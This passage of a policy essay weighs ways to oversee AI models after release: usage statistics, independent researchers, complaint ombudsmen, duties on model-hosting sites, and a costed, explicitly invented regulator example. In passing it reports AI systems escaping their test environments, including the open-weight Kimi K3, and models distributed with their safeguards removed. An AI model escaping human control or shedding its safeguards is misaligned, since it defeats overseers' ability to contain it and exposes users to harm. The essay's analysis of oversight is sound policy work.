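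Many people would object to a government monitoring what they ask a chatbot. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) itself warns that official scanning of private chats limits political freedom, and compares its extreme form to the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on people's phones.

Most of the requested figures are totals and reveal nothing about any one person. But to record the purpose of a request, a person or a program has to read the conversation, for example to decide whether it counts as therapy. Stein and Dunlop mention the option of monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. This would protect private users well, but it would exclude companion apps, where pooled figures might reveal a danger to teenagers.

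Companies object that competitors could use such figures to find gaps in the market. Stein and colleagues reply that limited publication might increase competition, and warn that complete secrecy has caused problems in other industries by setting commercial interests against public safety.

This approach is harder to apply to privately run models. Cloud companies can report how much computing their customers use, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data from many small owners of private hardware would be difficult. A survey could still reach businesses such as insurers, though fraudsters could not be expected to answer truthfully. The US Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI, and it could add a question about whether they run their own model and which one.

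### Researchers and complaints

Outsiders discovered most of the known failures of AI toys, and several proposals would make such work easier. Stein and colleagues want governments to fund independent researchers, give them access to data that companies don't publish, and protect their investigations, since a tester who deliberately triggers a chatbot's failures may be breaking its terms of use. Stein and Dunlop want regulators to require companies to open their systems to vetted researchers.

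The researchers who found the EchoLeak flaw told Microsoft, which repaired it. A researcher who finds a similar flaw in a merged, compressed model may have nobody to tell, because the person who made the copy may be anonymous and the original developer can't repair that copy. A public body could at least receive the report and pass it to the websites that distribute the model.

Stein and colleagues mention the option of letting ordinary people report harm to an ombudsman, an official who takes up complaints. New York will also accept reports from the public, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but only about critical safety incidents. An ombudsman could also accept complaints about a wrong letter or an alarming toy. Many complaints would be mistaken or trivial, and people can complain only about harm they notice. But a sudden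 rise in complaints about one product would be a good reason to test it.

### Duties for websites and hosting companies

Websites that distribute models are much easier to find than the people who modify the models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes these websites and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to check users' identities and monitor use. Proposed duties range from carrying safety warnings to removing models on an official's order.

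MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes one of the stricter proposals. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy wants to include them, ban any that fail, and enforce the ban through websites such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but "only at the right chokepoints".

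The websites have their own rules but enforce them unevenly. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The site removed one model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. The rules also differ between sites. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Hugging Face explicitly prohibited models of identifiable people made without their consent, but Civitai, a popular site for image models, did not.

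The obvious objection is that bad actors will move to other sites, and there is good evidence that some do. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied eight websites and found 23,947 image models that their makers openly advertised for uses the major sites prohibit or restrict. Civitai and a site called CivArchive accounted for 79% of them. CivArchive publishes no content policy and exists to keep track of models from other sites, which makes the pair a less promising target for regulation than their share suggests. The day after Civitai tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive.

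About 41% of the models had copies on more than one site, and about 12% were still available after their original site had banned them. The 12% is a share of the models that Wang and colleagues could find, which probably didn't include models that had disappeared everywhere, so it doesn't measure how often bans fail.

MacCarthy replies that bans can be worthwhile even if some people evade them, as with guns and child sexual abuse material. A banned model would still circulate on hidden websites, but ordinary companies and users would mostly avoid it. That seems right for casual users, who account for much of the demand, but a determined criminal needs only one copy. MacCarthy concedes that websites and companies outside US jurisdiction are the main difficulty, and proposes international cooperation, particularly with China, to address it.

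A broad duty to remove models would also take down much legal material. Wang and colleagues counted as harmful anything that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, so 76% of their collection is for sexual or nude images, many of which are legal for adults in many countries. Copyright and trademark infringement is another common category, which overlaps with the first. Only 1,105 of the models, less than 5%, were in the category for sexual content involving minors. A law could require websites to remove those first and leave up most other models, including those that researchers study.

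Without removing anything, websites could also require uploaders to name the parent model and list their changes. The sites themselves could put warnings on affected copies and forward safety notices to everyone who downloaded them. An authority could begin with the few accounts that do most of the copying. Companies that run models for others are another promising target because they can log requests and close accounts, which a download site cannot do once somebody has the file. Wang and colleagues found two such companies that offered 3,930 of the image models over the internet.

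### The case for staying near the frontier

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.ai published a much narrower plan in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the best available models. For models well below that level, it recommends simplified evaluation and self-governance.

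The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what people can already do. If criminals can get the same help from cheap existing tools, another small model adds little risk, while new rules could slow thousands of harmless projects. Z.ai has a commercial interest in light regulation because it makes open-weight models, but the plan doesn't exempt the company's own best models. Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing its parameters.

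The framework relies on indirect signals to monitor open models after release. Developers would look for patterns of abuse in comparable closed models, examine modified copies on public websites and share warnings with one another. If criminals began using a closed model to write a new kind of scam, others would probably be trying the same with open models. According to the framework, these signals do not make up for the loss of direct observation. They could also mislead, since some people choose an open model because a closed one refused or banned them.

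The plan leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because it finds "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this worse than closed release. The incidents of July 2026 do not contradict that, because the models involved were closed. MacCarthy notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. This is evidence that open models can escape too, but not that openness makes escape more likely.

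However, a lack of evidence is a weak argument when few people can collect any. OpenAI and AISI could investigate their incidents because they had logs, but an agent that misbehaved on a private computer might leave a record that only its owner could read. Under the framework, loss of control will be added if new evidence appears, but the framework's indirect signals are unlikely to provide that evidence.

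Two of the risks the framework does include are also not confined to powerful models. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, and a flaw in a popular base model can spread to many products. Both can happen to the insurer. Any one small model probably does much less harm than a powerful one, which justifies lighter monitoring but not necessarily none.

The best argument for the narrower plan may be that experts' attention is limited. An expert who spends the week on complaints about talking toys can't spend it studying whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Agarwal and Nene's approach partly addresses this, because a telecommunications regulator can collect reports about phone networks without taking staff from an AI safety institute. The conflict is sharper in a country where one small agency does everything, and a separate budget for each task would make sense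 there.

### One regulator with €3 million a year

All the figures in this example are invented. A regulator with €3 million a year oversees 10,000 AI products from different companies. Of these, 500 are dangerous, meaning they give a harmful answer in 1% of conversations. In 300 of the 500, the cause is that they use the same compressed copy of an open-weight model, and this copy no longer refuses harmful requests. The other 200 have unrelated faults. The regulator doesn't know about any of these faults. Companies fix every fault that they report or the regulator finds.

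Under universal reporting, every company must report any harmful answer it learns about. The companies send five reports each, 50,000 in total, and each takes an official an hour at €60, which uses up the regulator's whole budget. If one in five companies with a dangerous product notices the problem and reports it, the regulator learns of 100 dangerous products. Each report also takes the company three hours to write, which at the same hourly rate costs the companies €9 million in total, three times the regulator's budget.

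With random tests, the regulator buys products and holds 300 conversations with each, at a cost of €1,500 per product. It can test 2,000 products a year, a fifth of the market. The chance that 300 conversations expose a failure rate of 1% is about 95%, so the tests find

500 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 95 dangerous products.

They also estimate the failure rate for the whole market, because the products are a random sample. By this estimate, about 4% to 6% of all products fail the test.

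The third option is to supervise two websites and the three accounts that make most of the compressed copies, at €200,000 for each of the five. Their operators must record what they distribute and forward warnings. For another €500,000, the regulator tests the 200 most popular copies and finds the faulty one. The warning reaches 60% of the 300 affected companies, and two-thirds of those act on it, so 120 products become safer. The total cost is €1.5 million, half the regulator's budget. The other half can pay for 1,000 random tests, which find about 36 of the remaining 380 dangerous products.

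| Design | Cost to the regulator | Dangerous products fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal reporting | €3 million | 100 | relies on companies to notice and report |
| Random tests | €3 million | 95 | misses rare failures and products that testers can't buy |
| Duties on websites and accounts | €1.5 million | 120 | misses faults that don't come from a shared copy |
| Those duties plus 1,000 random tests | €3 million | about 156 | relies on shared faults and on warnings reaching people |

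The combination does best here, but the ranking depends on the assumptions. If software cut the cost of handling a report to €6, universal reporting would cost the regulator only €300,000. The regulator could spend the rest of its budget on 1,800 tests and fix about 168 products, slightly more than with the combination, although companies would still have to spend their €9 million. The combination would fix only about 102 products if half the affected companies that the warning would have reached had instead downloaded their copy from an unsupervised foreign website.

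The number of products that share a fault matters even more. If all 500 dangerous products had unrelated faults, the duties on websites would fix none of them, and combining those duties with random tests would do half as well as random tests alone. The combination does better than testing alone only if more than about 130 of the 500 share the faulty copy.

Neither version would be likely to find a product that gives a lethal answer once in 100,000 conversations. To help find such products, the regulator could add a narrow duty to report serious injuries. If this brought in 1,000 reports a year, handling them would cost €60,000. That money would otherwise pay for 40 tests, which would find one or two dangerous products. A fraudster who wants a model without safeguards would ignore the warnings, and nobody can buy the fraudster's private system to test it.

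The regulator could check whether products share faults before committing itself. Testing 500 random products would use a quarter of one year's budget and find about 24 dangerous ones. The regulator could then ask the companies behind those 24 which model they use and where they got it. In this example, about 14 would name the same copy, if they had recorded what they downloaded.
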